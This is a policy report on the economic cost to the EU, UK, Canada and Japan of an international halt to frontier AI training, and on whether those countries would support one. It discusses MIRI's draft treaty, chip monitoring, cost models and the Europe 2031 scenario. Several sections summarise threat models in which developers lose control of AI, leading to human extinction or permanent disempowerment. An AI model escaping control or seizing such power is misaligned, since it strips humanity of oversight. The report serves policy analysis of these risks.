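# What a halt to frontier AI training would cost the European Union, the UK, Canada and Japan, and whether they would back one

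## The countries concerned and what a halt would stop

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. They write text and software, analyse data and carry out long tasks on a computer. The companies that develop them, known as frontier labs, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and all are American or Chinese owned. To train a model, a lab uses thousands of specialised chips to process large bodies of text and other data, adjusting the model's internal settings until it performs well. The usual measure of a training run's size is its compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it takes.

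Some researchers and campaigners want governments to stop or limit the largest training runs by international agreement. Most of them fear superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks and that its makers might not be able to control. The debate usually centers on the United States and China, which would have to restrain their own companies. The European Union, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, by contrast, buy frontier models and sell hardly any. Some argue that these economies would lose little from a worldwide halt and should support it. Others want them to build their own frontier models, and still others want them to secure access to foreign models and use them well. Even if a halt would cost these economies little, their governments might not support it, because they fear Washington's reaction or see no chance of bringing a halt about.

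### Four middle powers

Diplomats call states of this rank middle powers. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, note that scholars of international relations have never settled on a definition, and that classifications draw on military and material strength, regional influence, conduct in multilateral institutions and how a government describes itself. Writers on AI policy often use the phrase more narrowly, for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues instead count any jurisdiction, wealthy or not, that hosts no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or rules can affect how companies deploy the models, including Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile. *Capability club*, a commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank,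 names the EU, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea.

In this report, "middle power" means an advanced economy outside the United States and China that has influence but no home-owned frontier lab. The definition keeps the wealth test because the question is about income, and a rich economy has more firms able to use better models and more public money to build its own models.

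The EU is a bloc of 27 states, so it is hard to treat as a single country. Schwab and colleagues treat it as one jurisdiction, which works for law because the EU's AI Act of 2024 applies in every member state. It works less well for industry, or for public spending and defence, where national governments hold most of the power. The bloc's best-known developer of large models, Mistral, is French, and ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, is Dutch. A loss that is trivial for the EU as a whole could therefore be serious for the Netherlands.

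### How far they are from the frontier

The simplest measure is a count of models. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), lists 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from France, the UK and Canada. Japan does not appear, but the chart covers only selected places, so its count may not be zero. A model can also count as notable for its citations or historical interest, so a single entry is weak evidence of how close France or Canada is to building the best models.

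Training compute is a stricter test. California's law on frontier AI, Senate Bill 53, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, and Schwab and colleagues adopt it. Mistral and its Canadian counterpart Cohere both train and release general-purpose models, but outside estimates put both still below that threshold on 30 July 2026.

Mistral has since released a larger model, Large 4, which became generally available on 5 November. It has 1.05 trillion parameters (the internal settings that training adjusts), of which 52 billion are active at a time (Mistral, 2026). A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token (a fragment of a word). Leading models are trained on tens of trillions of tokens, according to Stanford HAI. If Large 4 was trained on 30 trillion, that would have taken about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under a tenth of California's threshold. This estimate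 is rough because it leaves out later rounds of training, and Mistral may have used more or less data.

On its *Mistral* page, Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, gives Large 4 a score of 26 on its Intelligence Index in the model's strongest setting. The company sometimes revises the index, so this score can't be compared with those the leading models earned on earlier versions. In *Where is Europe’s AI boom?*, the economics columnist Soumaya Keynes reports that only one of the top 64 large language models is European, though this is a cruder indicator. Japan also has developers, such as Preferred Networks and Sakana AI, but none of them is a frontier lab.

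The UK has a great deal of frontier work but no home-owned frontier lab. Google DeepMind, one of the strongest frontier labs, is run from London but owned by Google's American parent, Alphabet. Stanford HAI's table of organisations counts DeepMind's research under Google, which had twelve notable models in 2025, and similar attribution may help explain why the British total is so low. A halt would still affect the UK because many of the salaries and much of the skill are in London, even though the profits and the final say over what to train are in California.

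Computing capacity is just as lopsided. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, a tracker that the research organisation Epoch AI bases partly on customs records, 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. That leaves about 18 per cent for everyone else, including the Gulf states and South-East Asia. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that an area wider than the EU has roughly 5 per cent of the world total, and NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order* puts the EU alone at under 5 per cent. The evidence for Japan and the UK is older. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which uses data from early that year, describes both countries, along with Germany, as marginal.

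A data centre's location is also a poor guide to who controls it. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t*, citing Oxford University research, counts 87 AI computing hubs controlled by American companies, 39 by Chinese ones and 6 by European ones. The EU plans to add its own AI gigafactories, which are very large computing sites with public support, but for now a data centre in Frankfurt or London may well have an American owner.

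### What a halt would stop

Proposals for international limits on frontier AI come in three main forms. A halt stops training runs above a set amount of compute worldwide but allows existing models to stay in use. In its full form, it also restricts research that would let developers get around the halt. A compute cap limits the size of training runs but does not restrict research. Pacing slows the improvement of frontier models without stopping it.

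The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction, published a full treaty text for a halt in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) centres the treaty on limiting the size of training runs. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the fifteen articles, the treaty also sets a separate limit for post-training, the further training of an existing model.

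| Training run | Rule in MIRI's draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval beforehand, monitoring during the run |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Ban |
| Any training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |

The upper threshold is low. According to MIRI, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that was relatively cheap to train, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. By the rough estimate above, Mistral Large 4 would exceed the limit about ninefold, so a halt on MIRI's terms would stop Europe's leading developer along with the American and Chinese labs. To train a model in the monitored band, a company in Paris or Toronto would have to hand over its code and data for supervised review and get the consent of both an American and a Chinese inspector.

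The halt would be enforced through chips, because frontier training needs thousands of them and few firms can make them. States would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into monitored sites. (The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university lab.) Chip factories would be monitored or closed. Sales of advanced chips and the equipment to make them would need approval, so the agreement would also cover ASML's sales.

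The research rules are the most intrusive part of the draft. They restrict work on more efficient training methods, training spread over many locations, faster AI chips and ways to manufacture those chips. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but defend them because the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling by a factor of three each year. They think the rules can stay narrow, since perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research.

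A halt would stop the development of stronger general-purpose models, but much of today's AI would continue. Companies and public bodies could keep using existing models, though anyone running them on more than a small cluster would have to use a monitored site. The draft explicitly allows narrow applications such as medical diagnosis, scientific discovery, industrial automation and self-driving cars. The new technical body that polices the agreement could also authorise special training runs for safety or medicine.

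An Executive Council, made up at first of the United States and China, would have control and decide by consensus. Other states would join later for security and access to AI infrastructure, or because of sanctions. Members could go as far as cyber or military action against a state or company that tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues concede that the plan gives up useful capabilities, surrenders the American lead, burdens industry and financial markets, and could help authoritarian governments. They also say the political will for it does not yet exist.

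A compute cap would be far looser than MIRI's halt. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that even a cap below what developers commonly use would not stop progress, because data and algorithms would keep improving. At the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues cite, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would fit under a ceiling of 10²⁴ in a little over four years. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly without large runs to test them on, so four years is better read as the fast end of the range. A cap would therefore delay better models for users in Europe or Japan, while MIRI's halt would prevent them for as long as it lasted.

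Pacing, the form that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, has backed, leaves still more room. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that training compute for the most notable models has grown 4.1 times a year since 2010. If states agreed to limit that growth to a doubling each year, the largest run after three years would be 8 times today's, compared with about 69 times on the old trend. The forms can overlap in practice. Finke imagines a cap that signatories raise in steps as they meet agreed conditions, and a cap that rises on a regular schedule is hard to distinguish from pacing.

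### What counts as a cost

The cost of a halt to a country is the income it would have had without the halt, minus the income it has with it, over a stated period. Four parts make up the difference:

**Cost = D + P − M − A**

D is the income from developing and supplying frontier AI that the country loses: profits and salaries in its own labs and in foreign labs on its soil, sales of chips and chip-making equipment, and the earnings of data centres that would have served new models. P is the productivity its firms and public services would have gained from better models. M is the money they would have paid abroad for those models. A is the adjustment losses the country avoids, such as the earnings that workers replaced by the new models would have lost while they looked for other jobs.

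The cost of a halt depends only on how much future models would have improved on today's. European firms would keep using existing models and paying American companies for them, so the calculation leaves out those gains and fees. Suppose a better model would have been worth 100 euros to a firm in Lyon, and the firm would have paid a lab in California 30 euros for it. The halt then costs France 70 euros. If the model would also have caused more than 70 euros' worth of disruption elsewhere in France, the halt's monetary cost to the country would be negative.

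A lower risk of catastrophe is also a benefit, but it should be counted separately from the economic effects. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10 per cent. Almost no loss of income would outweigh a risk that high, while a risk near zero would not change the calculation, so including it would make the result depend on the risk estimate rather than on the economies. A purely economic estimate is also politically useful, because Scher and colleagues expect that some will support a halt without sharing their fear of AI escaping control.

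How much a country would lose from a halt depends heavily on the baseline, meaning what would have happened without one. The comparison should be with a future in which AI keeps developing, rather than with today's economy. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A halt forgoes a lot if that investment would have produced much better models, but little if progress was about to flatten anyway. Access matters as much, because a country loses less if its firms would have received the new models late or in a restricted version. Diffusion, the spread of existing models into firms and public bodies, also reduces the loss for a while, because a company that has barely begun to use today's models can keep gaining from them for years after a halt.

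The cost of a halt rises faster than its length. In a purely illustrative case, an economy grows by 2 per cent a year if models keep improving and by 1.5 per cent if they stop. After a two-year halt, its income is 1 per cent lower than it would have been, and the accumulated loss is about 1.5 per cent of one year's income. After twenty years, its income is about 9 per cent lower, and the accumulated loss equals a full year's income. In this example, a halt ten times as long costs almost seventy times as much, because each year of slower growth widens the gap left by the years before.

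Scher and colleagues at MIRI speak of a halt lasting decades and doubt that five years would be enough. The halt would end when certain conditions were met, such as an established consensus that methods for controlling superintelligence work. A state that wanted to leave sooner would have to give twelve months' notice and cooperate while the others made sure it could not build superintelligence. Finke recommends a halt of fixed length, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for resuming development. Under that proposal, a state would have to give four months' notice to leave.

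## The case that they lose little and should support limits

A country without a frontier lab might seem a natural supporter of a halt, because the companies that would have to stop are somebody else's. In its strongest form, the argument runs as follows:

1. The companies that develop frontier models keep most of the profit, and those companies are foreign.
2. A halt leaves existing models in use, so a middle power keeps what it already gains from AI.
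3. If development continues, the leading countries will pull further ahead of everyone else.
4. A halt would give middle powers time to build capacity of their own.
5. A halt would therefore cost a middle power little.
6. A country that would lose little from a halt should support one.

Published arguments contain the first four claims, though rarely together, and mostly leave the claim of low cost implicit. The final step is a reconstruction, added because without it a cost estimate would not lead to any conclusion about policy.

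### Profits, existing models and the widening gap

Mistral makes the claim about profits most directly. A spokesperson quoted in mitk.am's *Եվրոպայի առաջնորդները հրաժարվում են առաջատար արհեստական բանականության մրցավազքից* (2026), an Armenian-language news report, says that much of the value of frontier technology stays with those who create it rather than those who build on it. Mistral concludes that Europe should keep developing frontier models, so the premise can support building as easily as stopping. Von der Leyen disputes the premise, saying in mid-September that Europe need not develop the frontier technology itself to get the most out of it. If she is right, much of the value goes to users, and European users would miss out on it in a halt.

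A halt would cost a country that only buys models the share of the extra value from better models that the labs would not have kept, before any savings on disruption. If the labs kept 90 per cent, the country would lose 10 euros of every 100 in extra value. If they kept 30 per cent, as in the example of the firm in Lyon, it would lose 70. The low-cost argument therefore holds only if the labs keep nearly all the value, which is a much stronger claim than that they make most of the profit.

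Forethought, a research organisation, gives reasons to think that countries outside the United States could share in the gains from AI. AI creates value only when combined with things such as factories, experienced staff, supplier relationships and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States. Companies that produce general-purpose technologies often capture only a small part of the gains, and rival labs may undercut each other on price. Forethought presents this as the hopeful case, and it holds only if middle powers keep their access to frontier models.

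The claim that existing models would stay in use comes from the halt proposals, including the draft by Scher and colleagues. It covers only the gains a country already has, but the loss from a halt would be in future gains.

Writers on middle powers focus mostly on the widening gap with the leaders in AI. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, describes a dilemma for mid-sized economies. If they adopt American or Chinese systems, the suppliers' home states could take their data, restrict services, withhold the best models or impose poor terms of trade. If they hold back to avoid this, breakthroughs elsewhere could leave them further and further behind in productivity, science and military strength. The blueprint proposes that these countries develop AI together rather than halt it. *The AI Balance of Power*, from the American think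 tank the Council on Foreign Relations, is less hopeful about such plans. It questions whether AI sovereignty is more than a "pipe dream" for middle powers if training stays this expensive and advanced models begin to help develop their successors.

Silicon Continent's *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe* explains that the leaders might pull away because a lab with a better model can use it in its own research and spend the revenue on a still better one. Google DeepMind has fallen further behind Anthropic and OpenAI over the past year, which fits this pattern. But Google is selling Anthropic millions of chips that it could have given to DeepMind, so it apparently expects less from the next few years than Anthropic does. If progress slowed, other providers, including European ones, would have a better chance. This gives some support to the claim that time would help, but it concerns a slowdown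 in which Mistral could keep training larger models, which MIRI's terms would not allow.

*From Bill Gates to Bernie Sanders, most agree the AI arms race*, an opinion column reposted by the Argentine site Formosa Deportiva, makes the most explicit appeal to economic self-interest. The columnist considers an international agreement unlikely and wants the EU to act alone by banning exports of ASML's machines, which would stop the supply of new advanced chips. The United States would probably retaliate by cutting ASML off from its American suppliers. The columnist argues that the ban would still be in the EU's interest because the bloc would "cease to fall behind in relative terms" in models and compute.

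A halt can narrow the EU's income gap with the United States and still leave the EU poorer than it would have been. Suppose both start with an income of 100. With continued progress, the United States reaches 130 and the EU reaches 115, while with a halt both reach 105. The halt closes a gap of 15 points but leaves the EU 10 points poorer. A government that fears domination might accept that trade, while a finance ministry that needs the tax revenue might not. The column's own method also starts with a large loss, since ASML is Europe's most valuable company and its machines sell for about $400 million each.

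A country's relative position helps explain whether it might want a halt. According to The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, China has good reason to refuse a slowdown. It seems to be closing the gap in advanced models and is adding electricity supply much faster than the United States, so a slowdown would preserve the American lead just as China's strengths begin to matter. A country that is falling further behind has the opposite incentive.

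### Why a lead might become permanent

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) describes the most dramatic version of the gap. It assumes that states fail to agree on any way of preventing dangerous AI, and it focuses on scenarios in which progress is fast and AI does most AI research.

According to the paper, once AI systems can do the tasks that now hold research back, everything else depends on how good a country's best AI is at improving AI. The country with the best system improves fastest, so its lead grows. It can then turn that lead into military capabilities until it has overwhelming superiority over every other actor, which the paper calls a decisive strategic advantage.

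Automation alone would not make a lead grow in this way. If two countries' systems both double in ability every year and one country is a year ahead, the follower always has half the leader's ability. The gap widens if better systems speed up the doubling. If the leader's systems double once in the first year, twice in the second and three times in the third, a follower one year behind goes from half the leader's ability to a quarter and then to an eighth. The argument therefore depends on accelerating progress and on followers being unable to catch up by copying. China's apparent gains on the American labs suggest that copying and cheaper methods still work today, when people do much of the research, but they are weaker evidence about a period when AI does that research.

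The paper expects a race of this kind to end in one of three ways:

- One superpower wins and dominates all other states permanently.
- A superpower that is about to lose attacks the leader's AI programme, and a major war follows.
- The developers lose control of their AI, which leads to human extinction or leaves people permanently without power.

War becomes more likely if rivals can observe the leader's programme or predict its progress, because they can then tell when their last chance to stop it has come. The paper makes no detailed forecast for a future in which AI progress levels off before this point, but it describes dangers there too, including weapons that undermine nuclear deterrence and mass unemployment that concentrates power in a few hands. Middle powers would also lose diplomatic leverage if American or Chinese companies automated large parts of their economies.

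### The Vassal's Wager

In this model, middle powers can neither win the race nor stop it on their own. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay it by withholding chips or the equipment to make them, but according to the paper, the superpowers would build domestic supply chains within a handful of years. Nuclear-armed middle powers such as Britain and France could threaten to use their weapons. Rivals would have reason to doubt that threat, because nobody could say exactly which piece of AI research would trigger an attack, and a nuclear threat can't be carried out in small steps.

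The remaining strategy, which the paper calls the Vassal's Wager, is for a middle power to ally with one superpower and hope that it wins. For the strategy to succeed, the superpower must get to overwhelming AI first, keep control of it and avoid a war with its rivals. It must then respect the sovereignty of an ally that can no longer resist it. If each of these four conditions had a 70 per cent chance of being met once the earlier ones had been, the strategy would have a 24 per cent chance of success. These figures are only illustrative, but they show that the strategy can be likely to fail even when each condition is fairly likely to be met.

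An ally may have more bargaining power than the word "vassal" suggests. Chatham House, a British think tank, points to the United Arab Emirates, which gave up on full technological independence in return for advanced American models and a place in the US data centre network. It used its capital, energy and location to win good terms, and Chatham House calls it a valued partner, "not a vassal state". This is good evidence that aligning with Washington can work while Washington needs what an ally has to offer. But the wager concerns a later stage, when a superpower with superintelligence might need very little from anyone.

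In *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, Caudron, a writer on technology and geopolitics, calls the fear of domination "nonsense". He argues that no superpower could use AI as an economic or military superweapon without bringing down the whole world order. His argument is persuasive as long as the superpowers depend on that order for customers and suppliers. It is less persuasive if AI can replace foreign workers and factories, and nobody yet knows whether it will.

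### An agreement among middle powers

After building its model, the same team proposed a binding agreement that middle powers could start without the United States or China. Its main purpose is to pressure states that stay outside. It would work alongside a system for verifying a halt, such as the one in MIRI's draft.

Members would begin by imposing comprehensive export controls on AI hardware and software and restricting imports of AI services from non-members. If an outsider pursued more dangerous AI research, the penalties would rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. The agreement would specify in advance which research triggers which penalty. All members would then act together, making it harder for a superpower to single out one of them for retaliation.

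The most radical clause in MIRI's draft would have members treat the most dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, which in extreme cases would allow them to claim a right of self-defence before any attack had taken place. The draft limits force to narrow, targeted operations after other methods have failed. MIRI concedes that its measures depart significantly from established custom, but argues that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, does not allow stable mutual deterrence, because whoever automates AI research first may win outright.

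The agreement would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20 per cent of the world's GDP and 20 per cent of its population. Together, the EU, the UK, Canada and Japan would fall well short on population. Before it took effect, governments could declare their willingness to join without provoking the superpowers or paying heavily for a coalition too weak to achieve much. As more states joined, staying outside would cost more. The team hopes that eventually either superpower could badly weaken the other by joining, and that both would prefer halting to racing. The plan depends on timing, because a superpower that believed superintelligence was close might accept enormous economic losses to get it first.

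Pressuring the United States to join a halt would cost these countries much more than the halt itself. The argument that a halt would cost little assumes that European and Japanese firms keep using existing models, most of which are American. But if the United States stayed out, the agreement would have its members restrict imports of those same AI services. While the pressure lasted, members could lose some of the AI they already use as well as future models, and could face American retaliation.

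### Danger and sovereignty as the main reasons

Most people who want middle powers to back limits do not claim that those countries would lose little. Miotti (2026), who runs the campaign group ControlAI and helped write the paper on the geopolitics of AI, bases his case entirely on security in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. He says no country has an interest in anyone, itself included, building a technology that could overpower any government's security forces. He also thinks there is little time to act, because better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could make a ban impossible to monitor within a few years.

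MIRI's *The Coalition* describes joining a halt as costly but expects states to join anyway because of the threat, just as the Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan. Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* also bases its case on global stability. It argues that the US and China have put their own interests before cooperation, so it falls to middle powers in Europe, Asia and elsewhere to build safety frameworks.

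Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who oversees the International AI Safety Report, told a policy audience in Ottawa by video in June 2026 that countries like Canada have "a lot to gain, but also a lot to lose" in the AI race. The losses he named included others using AI "simply to dominate us economically", according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. Bengio presents safety as the only way to reap the benefits of AI, and wants Canada and its allies to help shape a safer course for the whole world. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) notes that he has also signed a call for a moratorium on superintelligence. His Ottawa remarks would support a halt if safety required one, but they give no reason to think that Canada would lose little from it.

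On 24 September 2026 the European civic movement Eumans argued in Eunews, on democratic grounds, that a handful of companies and two governments should not set the terms for so consequential a technology. Earlier that month a researcher had resigned from Anthropic, warning that the labs were gambling with people's lives, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower improvement of AI models. Eumans was responding to both. It wrote that Europe has "room to choose" because it is not at the very front of the race. It proposed a network of smaller, open models, supported by 100 billion euros of EU investment in shared computing and research between 2027 and 2032.

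Eumans does not ask for a worldwide halt, and it accepts that local models alone would not remove the risks at the global frontier. It also does not treat Europe as insulated from a slowdown. European technology shares fell by about 2 per cent on the Monday after Amodei's essay, with ASML among the worst hit, and Eumans takes this as a sign that Europe is exposed to a race it does not control. One day's trading is weak evidence of lasting losses, but investors evidently expected a slower race to affect European companies.

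### Why a low cost is not a motive

Even if a halt turned out to be cheap, governments would need a reason to want it. Let C be the cost of the halt to a country, and B the value it places on benefits outside that calculation, such as a lower risk of catastrophe or a better chance of keeping its sovereignty. Let q be the amount by which the country's support raises the chance of a halt, and S the price of giving that support, including any retaliation from Washington. Supporting a halt makes sense if

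**q × (B − C) > S**

If B and C are both zero, the left side is zero, and any drawback to speaking up is a reason to stay silent. A low cost removes an objection to a halt but does not give a country a motive to support one, unless the cost is negative, meaning a halt would leave the country richer.

The cost of a halt can also matter little to a country that places a high value on reducing the danger. Suppose a country values the reduced danger at 200 billion euros, would lose 10 billion in income from a halt, and can raise the chance of one by one percentage point. Its support then has an expected value to it of 1.9 billion euros. If the halt cost nothing, that figure would rise only to 2 billion, whereas doubling the country's influence would raise it to 3.8 billion.

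Middle powers differ most from the United States and China in their influence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses game theory to show that, under certain conditions, a moratorium on superintelligence serves a state's own interest. But its players are superpowers, whose own choices largely decide whether the race continues. A policy adviser at the Ottawa meeting said that "nothing would happen" if Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, called for a pause. The adviser concluded that Canada needed a coalition of middle powers to back it up.

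Governments may also disagree that a halt would cost them little. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has warned that governments may resist measures that directly slow frontier AI because they want its economic benefits. Franklin (2026), who wants middle powers to press both superpowers for common safety rules, cites this warning and therefore recommends steps that let development continue, such as mandatory safety rules for every company operating in a middle power's territory and joint procedures for AI emergencies.

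A critic raised a version of this problem with the middle-power agreement, objecting that the United States could pressure members one by one and make it attractive to leave early. A member of the team behind the proposal agreed and suggested very heavy penalties for leaving. He added that the coalition would ultimately need governments deeply convinced of the danger of extinction or of permanent rule by a superpower, because more superficial motives could be easy to break.

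## The case for building their own frontier models

Another group of writers starts from the same widening gap but wants middle powers to spend the next few years building their own AI capacity. For them, the worst outcome is permanent dependence on AI that other countries own and can withhold. Their view of the stakes is widely shared. According to the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026), which draws on more than 100 experts, frontier AI is likely to bring one of the most consequential technology shifts in recent history. Some of these writers want middle powers to have a frontier lab of their own. Others think Europe has already lost that contest and want it to have enough chips, data centres and bargaining power to make it hard for anyone to cut off its access.

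### The "Europe 2031" scenario

The best-known warning of this kind is a work of fiction. *Europe 2031* (Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues, 2026) follows Caroline Dubois, a French official at the European Commission who can't get her superiors to take AI seriously, and Christian Vogt, a German founder in Silicon Valley. Its writers are mostly Dutch and German researchers, think-tank staff and investors. Daan Juijn directs research at the Arq Foundation, a Brussels think tank, and others have worked on the Dutch national AI plan and the International AI Safety Report. According to Europe 2031's *About* (2026), they wrote most of it in their free time, took no money from the AI industry and do not mean it as a prediction. One does research at Google DeepMind and another is a partner in a venture capital fund, though all took part in a personal capacity.

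The story begins in January 2025, and everything up to June 2026 is presented as fact, apart from the two characters' personal lives. Europe has 5 per cent of the world's AI compute and the United States has 80 per cent. Mistral has raised 830 million euros in a funding round, and OpenAI's latest round was 150 times as large. France, Germany and the Commission have missed their own deadline for founding a well-funded research organisation, the Frontier AI Initiative. Events after June 2026 are speculative, and invented companies replace the real ones, with Atlas leading in the United States, Zimo in China and Helios in Europe.

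In the story, Europe spends too little, and on the wrong things. In September 2026 the French president and the German chancellor promise a European frontier model. The Frontier AI Initiative gets 2 billion euros, and the Commission proposes that critical public services run entirely on European cloud and AI software by 2032. The following summer Zimo releases a model that lets anyone find and exploit holes in software. Public bodies that have already switched to weaker European tools can't defend themselves and have to pay ransoms. The US and China then stop their companies from releasing frontier models for anyone to download, which leaves Europe more dependent on closed American models.

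By 2028 Helios is still about eighteen months behind the Americans. In 2023 that lag meant being one generation of models behind, but labs now improve their models so fast that it means being many generations behind. Computing power runs short, and in 2029 the United States rations frontier AI by country. Most of Europe then gets half as much from American cloud companies as before, and too few member states vote for trade retaliation. European growth falls behind, foreign companies buy up struggling carmakers, and welfare costs rise while the tax base shrinks. In 2031 Washington demands control of ASML. The EU can become an American protectorate, side with China or decline in isolation.

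*Europe’s doomsday AI scenario comes alive* (Schaefer, 2026) reports that two days after Anthropic released its latest model, Fable, the US government told the company to block foreigners and anyone outside the country from using it. In the scenario, such a block does not come until 2029. The scenario's leaders also staked their policy on a European frontier model, whereas von der Leyen has said that Europe can do without one. The American order is good evidence that Washington will cut off allies, and most of the later decline in the scenario depends on that step. It is weaker evidence that Washington would ration AI for years, which would cost American companies a lot of sales.

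The scenario also assumes that AI will change economies as much as the industrial revolution did, within years rather than decades. In *Europe 2031 is a bet, not a forecast*, Frederike Kaltheuner objects that the story buries most of its assumptions. She argues that governments can err by ignoring a real danger or by committing themselves to act on one that proves unreal, and that the story depicts only the first mistake. The second could leave Europe with looser planning and labour rules and data centres without customers.

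### What the scenario's authors recommend

*Europe 2031* does not ask Europe to build the best language model, though readers often take it as a call to join the race. The scenario's official summary says Europe is unlikely to still be able to compete meaningfully in that field. In Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*, Juijn says more bluntly that Europe should assume "by default" that it has lost the present contest, but fund new approaches that might overtake today's models.

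Europe 2031's main recommendation is that Europe host far more computing power. Its compute forecast puts the world total at about 370 gigawatts in 2031, measured by the electricity the chips draw. On present plans, Europe would have slightly more than 5 per cent of that, about 20 gigawatts. It proposes raising the share to 15 per cent, about 55 gigawatts. Chip factories already run close to capacity, so data centres in Europe would hardly add to the world total, and nine of the ten extra percentage points would come out of the American share.

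American companies would have to build much of this, because few European firms can build at that scale. In Juijn and colleagues' epilogue, set in 2034, Caroline explains that Europe could have offered the American firms speed. She had proposed special zones where permits take three months instead of two years, since opening a single data centre a month earlier was worth billions to them. In return, Europe would insist that the sites stay under European law and that its own users get guaranteed access to frontier models.

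The authors also want the Netherlands, Germany and France to form a small coalition with countries such as Norway, the UK, Canada, Japan and South Korea. Each country has something the AI supply chain needs, and together they could demand access or safer models. They would also act faster than 27 member states. At home, the authors recommend investing in robotics and industrial AI and adopting the Danish labour market model, in which firms can dismiss workers more easily and the state pays for retraining and income support. They also think voters need a hopeful account of what AI could do for them, and admit they have not written one.

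The plan to host American data centres has drawn the most criticism. Schaefer quotes Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, who thinks such partnerships would give Europe a false sense of security. Caudron argues that American systems remain subject to American law wherever they are. Juijn defends the plan, arguing that in the worst case Europe could cut the power to American-owned sites, but only if they were on European soil. Caroline expects the extra capacity to serve most European customers, so switching it off would leave European hospitals and banks without AI too. The threat might still deter Washington while computing power is scarce, but a government could hardly use it over a minor dispute.

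### Sharing the cost of a frontier model

Europe's spending alone may be too small to reach the frontier, so other writers propose pooling it with that of other middle powers. ECFR calls for the EU to start a club to do this. It says a middle power can secure frontier AI either by depending on a superpower, which could exploit that dependence, or by building its own models, which no middle power can probably afford alone.

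Members of the club would first run joint research programmes on alternatives to today's methods, such as AI for robots, hoping for a breakthrough that would make frontier models cheaper. They would then share computing power. The EU would open its AI gigafactories to other members for a reasonable payment and access to their machines, including the UK's AI Research Resource and the computers planned under Canada's Sovereign AI Compute Strategy. ECFR accepts that even a cheaper method would need to scale up, so research alone would not be enough. The club could later offer its models to poorer countries that now have to choose between American and Chinese ones.

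*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, presents the case for Oxford's multinational blueprint and explains why sharing a model should save money. Training a model costs the same however many people use it, while the cost of running it rises with demand. Countries can therefore split the cost of training and then each run the finished model on their own machines. If a training run costs 3 billion dollars, ten equal partners pay 300 million each. The partnership doesn't reduce the cost of running the model, so each country still needs enough chips for its own firms and public services.

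A partnership could spread its chips and data across several sites. France's national supercomputing agency and the University of Bristol are working on federated learning, in which separate computing centres train one model together while each keeps its own data. Members could contribute in money or in kind and receive licences to use the model. Neither the article nor ECFR offers a formula for setting each country's share, which governments would probably argue about most.

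According to the article, these countries can already draw on plenty of talent, since 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who left for California years ago, and a public project would have to win them back. The article cites two precedents, CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and Airbus, which broke American dominance in aircraft. Both had more time than an AI project would. An airliner stays competitive for decades, whereas in *Europe 2031* Anthropic releases a new version of its leading model every three months.

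These proposals depend on whether a latecomer can catch up cheaply. The OECD.AI article points to DeepSeek and Mistral, which it says came close to the leading models for less money. *Europe 2031* calls this the wrong lesson to draw from DeepSeek, because a company with more chips also finds shortcuts more easily. Mistral's record since then supports this view, because better methods have not made up for its smaller training runs.

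Time is short on either view. The OECD.AI article warns that countries that wait may be left outside permanently. Allison Duettmann, who runs the Foresight organisation's AI programmes, told SPRIND, Germany's federal agency for breakthrough innovation, that a new European frontier lab could still matter if it started within "maybe two or three years".

### What builders would want from a halt

If countries are running out of time to catch up because the leaders keep advancing, stopping the leaders would give them more time. Neither ECFR nor the OECD.AI article discusses a halt, but their plans imply that a country that wants its own frontier model should favour limits that bind the leaders and let followers catch up. It should oppose a cap so low that its own lab would also have to stop.

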